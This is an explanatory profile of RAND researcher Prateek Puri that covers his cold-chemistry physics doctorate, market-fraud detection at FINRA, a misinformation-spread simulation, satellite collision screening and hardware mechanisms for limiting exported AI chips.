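# Prateek Puri: his career and research on AI and technology policy at RAND

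## From experimental physics to policy research

Prateek Puri is an information scientist at RAND, a US nonprofit research institute that studies public policy, much of it for government sponsors. A physicist by training, he joined RAND in 2022 and works on the threats and opportunities that artificial intelligence presents to policymakers. In July 2026, his RAND staff page listed misinformation first among his interests. He studies how large language models (models trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text) may speed its spread online, and how they might help prevent it. He also works on social and governance frameworks for containing AI's risks while keeping its benefits. In addition, he has built "surrogate" models, which use machine learning (fitting a program's behaviour to data instead of writing its rules by hand) to approximate physical systems, and has used them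 to forecast natural phenomena that matter to civilian and defence decisions.

Puri earned his bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in physics at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He finished the doctorate in 2019 under the physicist Eric Hudson, with a dissertation on collisions between very cold atoms and ions.

### Cold chemistry at UCLA

Molecules in an ordinary flask collide at a wide range of speeds and in many different internal states, so a measured reaction rate is an average over all of them. Cooling the reagents to near absolute zero removes much of that averaging. The experimenter can then choose the collision energy, and often the quantum state of one reagent, and observe how these affect the reaction. Puri (2019) took this approach in *Sympathetically-cooled quantum chemical dynamics*, which gives two reasons to study cold atom-ion collisions. They help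 explain how the thin matter between the stars formed, and they may offer a platform for quantum computing.

The apparatus joins two traps. The first, a magneto-optical trap, holds neutral calcium atoms. Six laser beams, tuned slightly below the frequency that calcium absorbs, cross at its centre. When an atom moves towards a beam, the beam's frequency relative to the atom shifts up into resonance, so the atom absorbs more photons from that beam than from the one behind it. Each photon gives the atom a small kick, and many absorptions slow it down. A pair of coils adds a magnetic field that is zero in the middle and grows outwards. The field shifts the atom's energy levels so that an atom straying from the centre absorbs mostly from the beam that pushes it back.

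The second trap holds the ions with a rapidly oscillating electric field, because no static field can confine a charged particle in all directions at once. Barium ions in the trap can be laser-cooled much as the calcium is. Molecular ions generally cannot, because a molecule that absorbs a photon may fall back into any of many vibrating and rotating states, most of which no longer respond to the laser. Puri's molecular ions therefore shared the trap with laser-cooled atomic ions, which drew away their kinetic energy through mutual electric repulsion. Physicists call this sympathetic cooling, hence the dissertation's title.

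To run a reaction, the experimenter overlaps the calcium cloud with the ions, waits, and ejects the ions into a time-of-flight mass spectrometer. The same voltage V accelerates every ion, and an ion of mass m and charge q takes a time t = L√(m/2qV) to travel a distance L. Heavier ions arrive later, and a new peak in the arrival times indicates a new chemical species.

The energy of the collisions is hard to control because the oscillating field that holds an ion also shakes it, and the shaking grows as the ion moves away from the centre of the trap. In one case Puri worked through, a stray field of only 1.5 volts per metre raised the ion's average energy from the equivalent of 0.04 kelvin to 0.9 kelvin. A chapter of the dissertation describes a remedy, which is to shuttle the ions back and forth through the calcium cloud to set the speed at which the ions and atoms meet.

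The best-known result from this machine came two years before the dissertation. In *Synthesis of mixed hypermetallic oxide BaOCa+ from laser-cooled reagents*, published in *Science*, Puri, Mills and colleagues (2017) reported making a molecular ion in which one oxygen atom binds two different metals, barium and calcium. Chemists call such a molecule hypermetallic because it contains more metal than the ordinary rules of valence suggest; ordinary barium oxide has one metal atom per oxygen atom. Others had studied such molecules before, but in hot plasmas, where too much happens at once to see how the molecules form. Puri was the first of eight authors from three institutions.

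The reaction starts with BaOCH₃⁺, a barium ion bonded to a methoxy group (an oxygen atom with a methyl group). A calcium atom displaces the methyl group, leaving BaOCa⁺. For the most common isotopes, the ion's mass rises from 169 to 194 atomic mass units, so by the formula above the product takes about 7 per cent longer than the reagent to reach the detector.

This shows that calcium entered the molecule, but not which calcium atoms reacted. Determining that was harder, because a working magneto-optical trap contains calcium in several states at once. Most of the atoms are in the ground state or in the short-lived excited state that the cooling laser drives. A few leak out of the cooling cycle into a long-lived excited state, the triplet state, in which the spins of calcium's two outer electrons point the same way. A triplet atom carries about 1.9 electronvolts more energy than a ground-state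 atom, whereas a collision at one degree above absolute zero supplies less than a ten-thousandth of an electronvolt. If a reaction needs even a modest amount of energy to start, cold ground-state atoms cannot supply it, so the energy has to come from light that the atom absorbed beforehand.

Puri and his colleagues studied the question through both theory and experiment. Electronic-structure calculations, which work out a molecule's energy from the behaviour of its electrons, showed that a triplet calcium atom can react with BaOCH₃⁺ without crossing an energy barrier. Lasers can move calcium atoms from one state to another, so an experimenter can test how the yield of product changes with the population of each state. Separate sections of the dissertation describe how the researchers searched for the pathway, verified the triplet route and ruled out the alternatives.

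The team then measured how fast the reaction went at collision energies equivalent to temperatures from 0.005 to 30 degrees above absolute zero, and for individual sublevels of the triplet state, and compared the rates with what physicists call capture theory. In its simplest form the theory works as follows. An ion attracts a neutral atom with an energy that falls off as the fourth power of their distance r. If the pair also has angular momentum, labelled by a whole number ℓ, a centrifugal term pushes them apart:

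V(r) = ħ²ℓ(ℓ+1)/2μr² − C₄/r⁴

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, μ is the pair's reduced mass and C₄ measures the strength of the attraction. The two terms together make a hump of height ħ⁴ℓ²(ℓ+1)²/16μ²C₄. A pair with enough energy to get over the hump spirals inwards and meets, while a pair with less flies apart. Counting the values of ℓ for which the pair gets over the hump gives the rate, assuming that every pair that meets also reacts. If there were a second barrier at close range, many captured pairs would separate without reacting and the measured rate would fall below the prediction. The measurements agreed well with the calculation, which supports the claim that the triplet route has no such barrier. The theory explains little about how the atoms rearrange once they are close together, so that part of the account relies on the electronic-structure calculations.

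Two later chapters deal with a complication of short-lived excited states. A calcium atom excited by the cooling laser emits a photon and drops back to its ground state after a few billionths of a second. Far from any ion, the laser soon excites it again. Close to an ion, the ion's electric field shifts the atom's energy levels out of tune with the laser, so an atom that drops back stays in the ground state. In colder collisions the atom and ion approach each other more slowly, so fewer atoms are still excited when they meet the ion. This can nearly stop the reaction, an effect that Puri called "reaction blockading" and observed between calcium and BaCl⁺, an ion of barium and chlorine. A second "catalyst" laser, tuned to the shifted levels, can restore the reaction by re-exciting the atom when it is already near the ion. Puri demonstrated this on collisions in which an electron moves from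 the atom to the ion.

The same BaCl⁺ ion also connects Puri's work to quantum computing. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, systems with two well-defined states that can also exist in combinations of the two, and the rotational levels of a polar molecule are a candidate. Such a qubit has to begin in a single known state. Sympathetic cooling slows a molecule down but leaves it vibrating and rotating as if it were at room temperature, so part of Puri's doctoral work was an effort to remove that internal energy too, through collisions with cold calcium atoms. To find out which rotational state a molecule was in, he worked on a technique that breaks the molecule apart with light. The dissertation reports only "progress towards" that technique and describes the whole effort as preparation for making a qubit.

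### Fraud detection at a financial regulator

Before joining RAND, Puri was a senior data scientist at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to RAND, he used deep learning, a type of machine learning with many layers of adjustable calculation, to flag people manipulating financial markets. He also processed petabyte-scale time-series datasets (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) on cloud-based systems and started projects that gave weight to a model's interpretability as well as its performance, according to *Dr. Prateek Puri*, a biography on the website of XPRIZE, a nonprofit that runs technology prize competitions.

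A time series is a record of values in order of time. Markets produce enormous amounts of this data because every order, cancellation and trade is time-stamped. Manipulation often shows only in the sequence of orders, each of which looks ordinary on its own. For example, a trader may place large orders to move a price, then cancel them before anyone can fill them. Models that learn patterns from past data are well suited to detecting such sequences.

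Interpretability means that a person can see why a model gave the answer it did. When a score marks a trader as suspicious, the regulator opens an inquiry, and investigators then have to point to specific conduct. A somewhat less accurate model that shows which orders raised the score may therefore be more useful to them than a more accurate one that doesn't. Neither biography states which schemes Puri's models looked for, how many they caught, how many honest traders they flagged, or whether FINRA used the interpretability projects, so the biographies don't show how well his systems worked.

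The biographies also give no dates for his FINRA post and no reasons for his moves from physics to finance and then to policy research.

### RAND and how to read the record

XPRIZE still gave his title as "associate information scientist" in December 2024, while RAND listed him as "information scientist" by July 2026. His title probably changed between those dates, provided both pages were current. XPRIZE published the biography on its annual-report site without stating what role, if any, he had at the organisation.

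RAND's page showed 13 items under his name in July 2026. They may not all be research reports, since the page sorts items by type of content, and the count may not include the preprints he has posted elsewhere. Six works from his RAND years give a fair idea of his range. The earliest are *Digital cloning of online social networks for language-sensitive agent-based modeling* (2024), on misinformation, and a working paper on governance features in AI chips that he wrote with Gabriel Kulp, Lennart Heim and other colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Space Domain Awareness* (Nacouzi, Jacques and colleagues), a study of satellite tracking for the US Space Force, came next, and RAND published its paperback edition in November 2024. The other three appeared within about three months of one another: *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant*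 (Matveyenko, Liu and colleagues, 2025), *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), and *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026).

| Date | Work | Form | Puri's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | *Digital cloning of online social networks for language-sensitive agent-based modeling* | Preprint | Joint work |
| January 2024 | Kulp, Heim and colleagues, on AI chips | RAND working paper | Joint work |
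| November 2024 | Nacouzi and colleagues, on satellite tracking | RAND report | One of eight; the order varies |
| December 2025 | Matveyenko and colleagues, on a research assistant | Preprint | Last of six |
| January 2026 | Puri, on low-compute AI models | Preprint, position paper | Sole author |
| February 2026 | Hodgson and colleagues, on AI security | RAND guide and online tool | Third of six |

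Five of the six are joint work, which limits what can be said about Puri in particular, and the order of names is little help. In experimental physics the first author has usually done most of the work and the last often runs the laboratory. The BaOCa⁺ paper fits that custom, with Puri first and Hudson last, but the custom is not a reliable guide at RAND. A library catalogue lists the satellite report under Nacouzi and puts Puri eighth of eight, but a bookseller lists the same eight people as Tran, Puri and colleagues, which makes him second. Readers of the catalogue could take him for a minor contributor or, if they applied the physics custom, for the head of the project, and readers of the bookseller's list would infer a different role.

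RAND's page for the security guide lists six authors without specifying what each contributed. Findings and recommendations in a joint report are therefore the team's, unless the report credits a part to one person. Puri's physics background is not enough to conclude, for example, that he built the satellite team's model of how orbits evolve.

*Small models, big threats* is the only one of the six works whose argument is certainly Puri's own. He is its only author, though he writes "we" throughout, as scientists do. He labels it a position paper, meaning that it openly argues for a view.

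## Modelling misinformation and satellite collisions

Researchers can test a remedy for online misinformation, such as a short course in media literacy, in a randomised trial. Predicting its effect across a whole platform is harder, because users influence one another and the topics keep changing. An inexpensive way to explore this is an agent-based model, a simulation in which many actors follow rules and the overall result emerges from their interactions. Most agent-based models of misinformation borrow from epidemiology. A user who shares a false post "infects" some followers, who may infect theirs, and each user has a fixed chance of being infected by any post, whatever its topic.

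In *Digital cloning of online social networks*, Puri, Hassler and colleagues (2024) replaced the fixed chance with one learned from the histories of real users. Puri was the first and corresponding author, and all four authors were at RAND. They called their simulation a "digital clone" because each simulated user copies a real account on X, then called Twitter.

### Building the clone

The team started from a single vaccine conspiracy post from May 2021, which had about 600 retweets. To find it, they sampled 2021 posts from an existing dataset on COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy, ranked them by retweets and read the top ten. They chose this post partly because it was coherent and made sense on its own. They did not publish its text, to protect the author's privacy.

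They then built a network from the accounts that had shared the post, which they identified using Brandwatch, a commercial service that monitors social media. For each account they downloaded what it had reshared between February and April 2021, along with any of its own posts that others had reshared. They linked two users if one had reshared the other at least once, and kept the roughly 10,000 users who reshared most. They didn't use lists of who follows whom because X limited how fast outsiders could collect them, and because people also reshare accounts they don't follow. The clone is therefore a set of very active users gathered around one anti-vaccine post, and doesn't represent X as a whole.

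An algorithm that groups densely linked users divided the network into nine communities. The largest, which the team labelled "COVID Vaccines", had 3,317 members, and the second largest, "Trump/Biden", had 2,709. The smallest was a leftover group of 27.

The central component estimates the probability that a given follower will reshare a given post. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists. One embedding represents the post, another what its author has usually written, and a third what the follower has usually reshared. The team used 96 numbers for the post and 24 for each user so that the estimate would depend more on the post's wording. They added data such as follower counts and past resharing rates, and fitted a gradient-boosted classifier, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting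 the errors of those before it.

The training period contained 35,330,188 posts and 130,432 reshares, a rate of 0.37 per cent. The team assumed that all of a user's followers saw every post, and counted each failure to reshare as a negative example. But many followers never saw the post, so the learned probabilities reflect both a user's interest and what X's feed showed them. Performance was nearly as good on July data as on April data, which suggests that people's sharing habits were stable for at least a few months.

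Suppose user A is about to reshare the vaccine post. The program calculates the probability that each of A's followers who has not yet caught the post will catch it. For follower B this might be 1 per cent. The program then draws a random number to determine whether B catches the post. If B does, B is assigned a random delay and joins a queue of users waiting to share. A second draw, based on B's past habits, determines whether B will reshare the post or quote it with a comment. If B quotes it, a large language model writes the comment, and the program uses both the comment and the original post to calculate the probabilities for B's followers. The program then moves to the next user in the queue and continues until the queue is empty. Because chance affects every step, the team ran each scenario 1,000 times.

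The language model was gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. The team prompted it with examples of a user's earlier quote posts and asked for the comment that the user would add to a new one. Only about 1 per cent of users had quoted often enough for the team to build and check such predictions. Partly for that reason, the whole component changed infection rates by less than 1 per cent, so the language model had little effect on the results below. Puri and colleagues expected this effect to grow as they covered more users. The component also raised the time for 1,000 simulations from about 20 seconds to about five minutes.

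### How well the clone matched the real network

The post's author had about 100,000 followers, ten times the population of the clone, so the two networks could not produce comparable totals. The team therefore multiplied every probability by a constant. They tried a range of values and settled on 3.0, which gave totals similar to the real one. At the average rate of 0.37 per cent, a user needs about 270 followers to pass a post on to one other person on average. The factor of 3.0 lowers that to about 90, so a cascade that would have died out can keep growing. Because the team chose the constant to make the totals match, the match is not evidence that the model is right.

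The distribution of infections across communities is more informative. For the vaccine post, the team compared the infected share of each community in the clone with the share in the real network and found an average error of 0.070. With one fixed probability for everyone, the error was 0.081, roughly 15 per cent larger. The learned model did better, but on only one event, and the team had built the network around it. If all nine communities count equally, one more or one fewer infection in the community of 27 people can change the average by 0.004, over a third of the gap between the two models. An error of 0.070 is also large unless the team rescaled the rates before comparing them, because some 600 retweets among roughly 9,900 users would be an infection rate of only about 0.06.

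In a further test on about 10,000 posts by users across the network, the team reported a "reasonable correlation" between the clone's infection rates and the real ones. In another, on about 1,000 posts by the user who wrote the vaccine post, only the text differed, and the correlation was positive but weak. A fixed-probability model would have predicted no differences between those posts. Most of the clone's predictive power therefore came from knowing who was posting, a modest result for a model whose main claimed advantage was its sensitivity to language. To save computing time, the team stopped these runs after the first round of sharing, so the tests don't cover how posts spread after that. They also included many posts that were not misinformation.

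The team also released one post on each of several topics into the clone. Posts about global warming, election fraud and a flat Earth spread widely, while a chicken soup recipe and a post about genetically modified food did not. With only one post per topic, the effect of the topic cannot be separated from that of the wording. For example, the post on modified food called organic food a scam and modified crops safe, a claim unlikely to appeal to a community suspicious of vaccines.

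### Blocking accounts and inoculating users

The clone was meant for testing countermeasures. In the first trial, the team simulated the spread of the vaccine post and ranked users by how many infections they caused, then reran the simulation with the top users unable to infect anyone. Infections fell steeply as the team blocked more accounts, up to 1,000.

The second trial simulated "inoculation", which here means teaching people to recognise misinformation. In the COVID Vaccines community, which had caused the most infections, the team lowered the infection probabilities of a varying share of members by about 20 per cent, a figure taken from a randomised trial of media literacy training. As more members received the simulated training, infections fell across the network.

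Both results come from simulations rather than field evidence. In both trials the team reduced some users' power to infect others, so a simulation built on infection was almost certain to produce fewer infections. The trials can add estimates of the size and shape of the fall, but these depend on the scaling factor and on later rounds of spread, which are largely untested. In the blocking trial, the team also chose whom to block with hindsight, using a simulation of the same post. A moderator would have to choose before the post spread, and blocked people may open new accounts or attract sympathy, neither of which can happen in the clone. In the inoculation trial, the team assumed the 20 per cent effect, and the simulation could not test it.

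The most defensible use of the system is to compare communities. If a platform can train only one, it could use a clone to choose which to try first, then check that choice in a real trial. Puri and colleagues presented the system as a proof of concept and noted that moderators would have to weigh any blocking against free expression and users' trust.

They also warned that others could turn the tools to "misinformation amplification". Propagandists, like moderators, could use them to rank the accounts that spread a post best, and could also test which lies catch on. The team hoped that publishing the methods openly would at least keep attackers from getting far ahead. That depends on defenders using the methods. Platforms are well placed to do so because they hold fuller data than any outsider, including who saw each post.

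### Language models as stand-ins for people

The team suggested, as one next step, replacing the classifier with language models fine-tuned on each community. Later research gives reasons to be careful. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) gave language models the profiles of 1,571 people from three surveys in the United States and South Korea. The models had to answer as each person would when asked whether a false claim was accurate and whether they would share it.

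Belief and sharing are only partly related, since people also share things to amuse or provoke, or to show whose side they are on. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.34 to 0.61 in the human answers, depending on the survey, and from 0.74 to 0.96 in the simulated ones. The simulated people were also much too predictable. Their profiles explained 58 to 87 per cent of the variation in their answers, compared with 4 to 23 per cent for the real respondents. The make-up of a person's social circle helped to predict the human answers but made almost no difference to the simulated ones, a serious defect in a tool for studying how claims pass between acquaintances.

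The 2024 classifier avoids the first of these problems because the team fitted it to actual reshares, without having to estimate what anyone believed. Fine-tuning a language model on the same records might avoid it too. Choi and colleagues tested models given only a written profile, so their results count against prompting more than against the team's proposal.

Newer models still have this difficulty. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, showed them Reddit comments and asked again. Six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated each person. When the models were given the person's real starting view, five of the six showed no systematic lean, though their answers were still off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point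 scale. When they also had to guess the starting view, all six failed. The simulated views changed more often than people's did, but by smaller steps, and the models' rankings of how convincing the comments were did not match the human rankings at all.

Pohl and colleagues inferred a risk of "simulation drift". If each round of a simulation starts from the views produced in the last, those views move further from any that a real person held, and the models become less reliable. The study covered only one round, so this prediction remains untested. The risk is a reason to anchor simulations in recorded behaviour, as the clone did.

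Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) took the idea of mutating posts much further in *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*. They gave gpt-4o, a later OpenAI model, 21 personas and had it rewrite news articles up to 30 times in a row, while an automated auditor checked how many of ten facts could still be recovered. A "young parent" persona lost 5.48 facts, averaged over the chain and across articles, while medical experts and investigative journalists lost fewer than two. The researchers classed an average loss above three as "propaganda", but a rewrite that only left out four details would qualify. They did not compare the chains with rewrites by people. On X, a quoted post stays intact beneath the comment, so quoting should not lose facts in this way.

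### Screening satellites for collisions

RAND's work for the US Space Force concerned conjunction assessment, which means estimating the risk that two objects in orbit will collide at a close approach. This work had a firmer standard to test against than the misinformation modelling, because physics predicts a satellite's position well, while it is hard to say how a rumour should have spread.

The process starts with a catalogue of each object's position and velocity, with the uncertainty in both. Analysts predict the orbits, allowing for the thin upper atmosphere, solar activity and the unevenness of the Earth's gravity. They define a volume around a satellite and look for other objects predicted to enter it. When they find one, the Space Force's 18th Space Defense Squadron issues a message with the predicted positions and uncertainties at closest approach. NASA stresses that these messages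 are proximity alerts, not collision warnings, because nobody has yet assessed the risk.

For a fast encounter, analysts usually work out the risk in the plane at right angles to the objects' relative motion:

P = ∬ (1 / 2π√det C) exp[−½ (x − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − m)] dx

Here m is the predicted miss, C is the covariance matrix for the combined uncertainty in the two positions, and the integral runs over a disc whose radius is the sum of the two objects' sizes. The same predicted miss can mean a low or high collision risk depending on C, so a tool that predicts positions well but estimates their uncertainty badly will give the wrong risk.

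The integral is quick to compute, but most of the computation goes into projecting the orbits and comparing them. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As Space Gets More Crowded, Space Force Needs New AI Tools*, Li Ang Zhang, who led the RAND team, said nearly 45,000 objects were being tracked, which makes about a billion possible pairs. He said the computers that did the work had been at capacity for at least ten years.

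Nacouzi, Puri and colleagues built two tools to reduce the load. The first is for elliptical screening, which sorts pairs of objects by whether one will pass through an ellipsoid around the other. The second, an orbital state propagator, is a surrogate model that predicts an object's future position and velocity and how the uncertainty in them grows.

Both tools use neural networks, and the team was particularly interested in the Bayesian kind, which suits tasks where the uncertainty matters as much as the prediction. An ordinary neural network has one fixed value for each internal weight and gives one answer, while a Bayesian one has a range of plausible values for each weight. Running it repeatedly with different values drawn from those ranges produces a spread of answers, and a wide spread is a sign that the prediction is unreliable.

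The team reported that the Bayesian networks offered a suitable trade-off against traditional processes and performed better than ordinary neural networks, on the measures most relevant to decisions about risk. Zhang described the trade-off as "much, much faster, but a little less accurate". Neither statement quantifies the loss of accuracy. The kind of error also matters, because a missed approach could lead to the loss of a satellite, while a false alarm wastes an analyst's time.

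Zhang's answer was to use the tools only for a "first cut", picking out the most urgent cases for analysts while the old computers ran the full calculations in the background. Those calculations would later reveal any close approach that the tools had missed, but only if the old computers could keep up, and the tools were built because they couldn't. The team could not test the tools on the old computers, which are classified. Zhang was confident that the tools would run on them because the team had developed the tools on "relatively old machines".

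RAND's companion report, *Characterizing the Impact on Mission Effectiveness*, examined what the Space Force would gain. The researchers interviewed people involved in the mission, mapped the assessment process in detail and built exploratory models. They looked for benefits in the speed of analysis, the amount of usable data and the time operators would have for harder tasks. XPRIZE similarly describes Puri's interest as giving people real-time information to make high-stakes decisions about collisions.

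Erwin (2025) reported in *U.S. military space tracking systems strain under new threats* that the Air Force Chief Scientist's office had commissioned the research. She wrote that RAND saw uses for AI in deciding where to point sensors, speeding up orbital calculations and finding possible collisions. For the nearer term, Zhang proposed using the team's tools until the Space Force finished ATLAS, a tracking system then two years behind schedule.

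That gap has since narrowed. The Space Force accepted ATLAS for operational use in late September 2025. According to Ayre in *ATLAS*, over the next six months or so operators used it to catalogue more than 1,883 objects and generate over 22.4 million sets of orbital elements, and officials began planning to retire the older system. This weakens the case for a stopgap, but perhaps not for faster screening. The experts Erwin spoke to before ATLAS launched doubted that it would be enough on its own, and about 47,000 objects were being tracked by then.

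## Limiting the use of exported AI chips through hardware

Export controls, which legally restrict selling or sending specified goods or technology abroad, usually take effect once, when the goods leave the country. This makes them a crude way to control AI chips, because a university that wants a few dozen for research can buy the same chips as a developer that links tens of thousands to train one of the most capable models. After the sale, the exporter has little control over who uses the chips or how many they link together.

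The US Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. Its control list puts the chips in class 3A090, and computers and components containing them in class 4A090. When the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules a year later, it also asked the public whether technical limits could justify exempting some of these products. In one example the bureau gave in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), up to 256 AI accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI's arithmetic, could exchange data quickly with each other, but their traffic with anything outside the group could not exceed 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Buyers could then train small and medium-sized models, but not the large ones that concerned the department. The bureau asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent, and for information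 on their cost, timing and likely demand.

A later notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) moved the deadline for comments to 17 January 2024. The day after that deadline, RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, an 81-page working paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues. Its subtitle repeats the bureau's question almost word for word. The paper introduced the idea of a hardware-enabled governance mechanism (HEM), a feature built into a chip that limits or reports how people use the chip, in support of a rule such as an export control. It proposed two such mechanisms, offline licensing and the fixed set.

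The authors, in order, were Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales, Everett Smith, Lennart Heim, Puri, Michael Vermeer and Zev Winkelman. Puri was fifth of seven, so the proposals should be credited to the whole team. Kulp and Heim have done more than Puri to develop the subject since. Heim writes on compute governance, the idea that governments can steer AI through the computing power it needs. In 2025, he and Kulp wrote a workshop report with Siu. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examined offline licensing and ways to verify a chip's location in detail. Kulp was by then a RAND fellow. Puri was not an author of either work.

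### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, a chip runs at full speed only while it has a valid licence. The licence is a small file cryptographically signed by an authorised issuer, and the owner can load it without keeping the chip connected to the issuer. The chip checks the signature, counts its use and slows down when it reaches the licensed amount. To restore full speed, the owner needs a new licence, which the issuer can refuse if the chip has gone missing or the owner has broken the terms.

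The following figures are an illustration and do not come from the paper. Suppose a licence covers 10²¹ operations and the chip performs 10¹⁵ a second. The licence lasts

10²¹ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about 11.6 days of continuous use. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the RAND design cuts an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its performance. At that speed, the work that took 11.6 days would take more than three years.

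A smuggled chip can still use up whatever remains on its last licence, so small licences limit the loss. But they also make honest customers renew more often. With the figures above, a data centre running 10,000 chips continuously would need about 860 new licences a day, and any interruption in the supply of licences would slow its work.

Some of the technology needed to limit exported chips already exists. According to Ansari, the RAND team noted that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips. A manufacturer could add logic that compares those counts with the maximum in a licence. The team also pointed to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features by licence. Intel's product shows that the technique can work in the market, but its customers pay to gain a feature, whereas the buyer of a licensed AI chip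 could lose performance they had already paid for.

### Fixed sets

A fixed set limits how many chips can work closely together by letting each chip communicate at high speed only with chips in an authorised group. Communication with everything else is much slower. In the bureau's example, the devices would identify one another by cryptographic signatures, and tamperproof hardware would hold the secret keys.

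This matters because the chips training a large model must repeatedly combine their results. As another example, with figures that are not from the paper, suppose they must exchange 140 gigabytes, enough for 70 billion model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) at two bytes each. The exchange takes about 0.16 seconds at 900 gigabytes per second, but 140 seconds at 1 gigabyte per second. If the chips compute for ten seconds between exchanges, they spend less than 2 per cent of their time waiting with the fast link and more than 90 per cent with the slow one.

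The limit slows large training runs without making them impossible. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities. A set of 256 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second without pause, would reach that figure in about 15 months. Chips ten times faster would need six or seven weeks, so the permitted set size would have to shrink as chips improve.

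Unlike a licence, a fixed set of chips needs no renewal and gives nobody continuing leverage over the buyer. It is also less flexible, since a legitimate customer whose needs grow cannot add chips to the group. Its main weakness is that developers are learning to train models with less communication between chips. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, but the trend undermines the assumption behind the bandwidth limit. Nobody has published a quantitative analysis of which bandwidth threshold would stop the largest training runs while still permitting legitimate scientific computing.

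### Protecting a chip's limits from its owner

Kulp and colleagues also analysed the threats to these mechanisms, the possible routes of attack and the protections available. Ordinary computer security mostly protects an owner from outsiders. Securing these mechanisms is harder because the likely attacker owns the chip, has physical access to it and may have a government's resources.

The protections the team described begin with secret keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. When the chip starts, it accepts only firmware (its built-in control software) with a valid signature. It can also produce a signed report of its state for another processor to verify, which is called remote attestation. Nvidia built these functions into the H100 for commercial customers who want to keep their data private on shared machines. They would need to be much stronger to withstand attacks by a government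 with physical access to the chip.

Because perfect protection is unlikely, Ansari recommends tamper-evidence, meaning that interference leaves signs an inspector can find. The approach is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify what states do with nuclear material. It suits a treaty that lets inspectors visit data centres, but it is much less useful against smuggling, because nobody will inspect a chip whose location is secret. For smuggled chips, the limit itself has to withstand tampering, or at least be so expensive to remove that assembling a large illegal cluster isn't worthwhile.

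### The case for HEMs and the objections

Ten days before the RAND paper appeared, the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) argued that export enforcement was an especially promising near-term use for on-chip mechanisms. Governments could update the rules through software after a sale, without having to settle them all before export.

The scale of smuggling strengthens that argument. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with as much combined computing power as one or two leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026. If those chips had needed regular licences, the issuer could have removed most of their value by withholding the licences, provided the protections held.

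In December 2024, CNAS (2024) proposed that the Commerce Department define a set of security features and exempt chips with those features from new export restrictions. This would give chipmakers a commercial reason to fund the research, because more controllable chips would have a larger market. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* made a similar proposal that included both fixed sets and offline licensing. It recommended phasing in the requirements, since some mechanisms could use functions already on the chip while others might need years of research.

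Critics say that the features could make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raised this objection to location verification and warned that the harm would extend to allied countries that rely on American chips. The objection is stronger for offline licensing, where a software fault or the theft of the issuer's keys could affect many customers at once. In response, some researchers have proposed publishing the design of the security hardware so that outsiders can look for flaws. Another reply is that the H100 already has many of the necessary security functions. Neither reply fully answers the objection, because existing security functions don't give an outside party the power to slow a customer's chip.

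The two RAND mechanisms intrude less on privacy than continuous monitoring. A fixed set doesn't have to report anything. Licence renewals reveal roughly how much computing a customer does, which may be commercially sensitive, but they don't have to reveal the data or the model. A location check reveals less about a customer's work than a licence renewal does, though it has to contact the chip from time to time.

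Trust is harder to secure through engineering. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, argued that rushing to require costly and unproven features "risks undermining global trust" in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Foreign buyers may reasonably hesitate to build a national data centre that Washington could slow down. Ansari regards this concentration of power as the main objection to remote disablement. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone disables a chip would reduce the danger, but no one has worked out the details. The bureau's exemption offers a simpler answer for buyers who currently can't get the chips, since a restricted chip may be better than none, but buyers who already have unrestricted access would only lose by the change.

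In March 2026 the association also questioned whether the technology was ready, calling the tracking requirements then before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, recalled the company's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm his account.

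Even if Foster is right, his account concerns tracking, which is considerably easier than limiting use. Ansari rated the mechanisms on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative:

| Mechanism | Effect | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Location check based on signal delay | Shows roughly where a chip is | Near-term: needs engineering but no fundamental research |
| Offline licensing | Slows a chip without a valid licence | Requires R&D: plausible, but no working prototype |
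| Fixed set | Slows traffic outside an authorised group | Speculative: a concept without a clear route to a product |

Ansari cites one estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. A programme begun when the RAND paper came out would therefore have reached that point between 2029 and 2032. During that time, older chips without the features would remain useful, and more countries might learn to make their own advanced chips.

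### The Chip Security Act and the rules of late 2026

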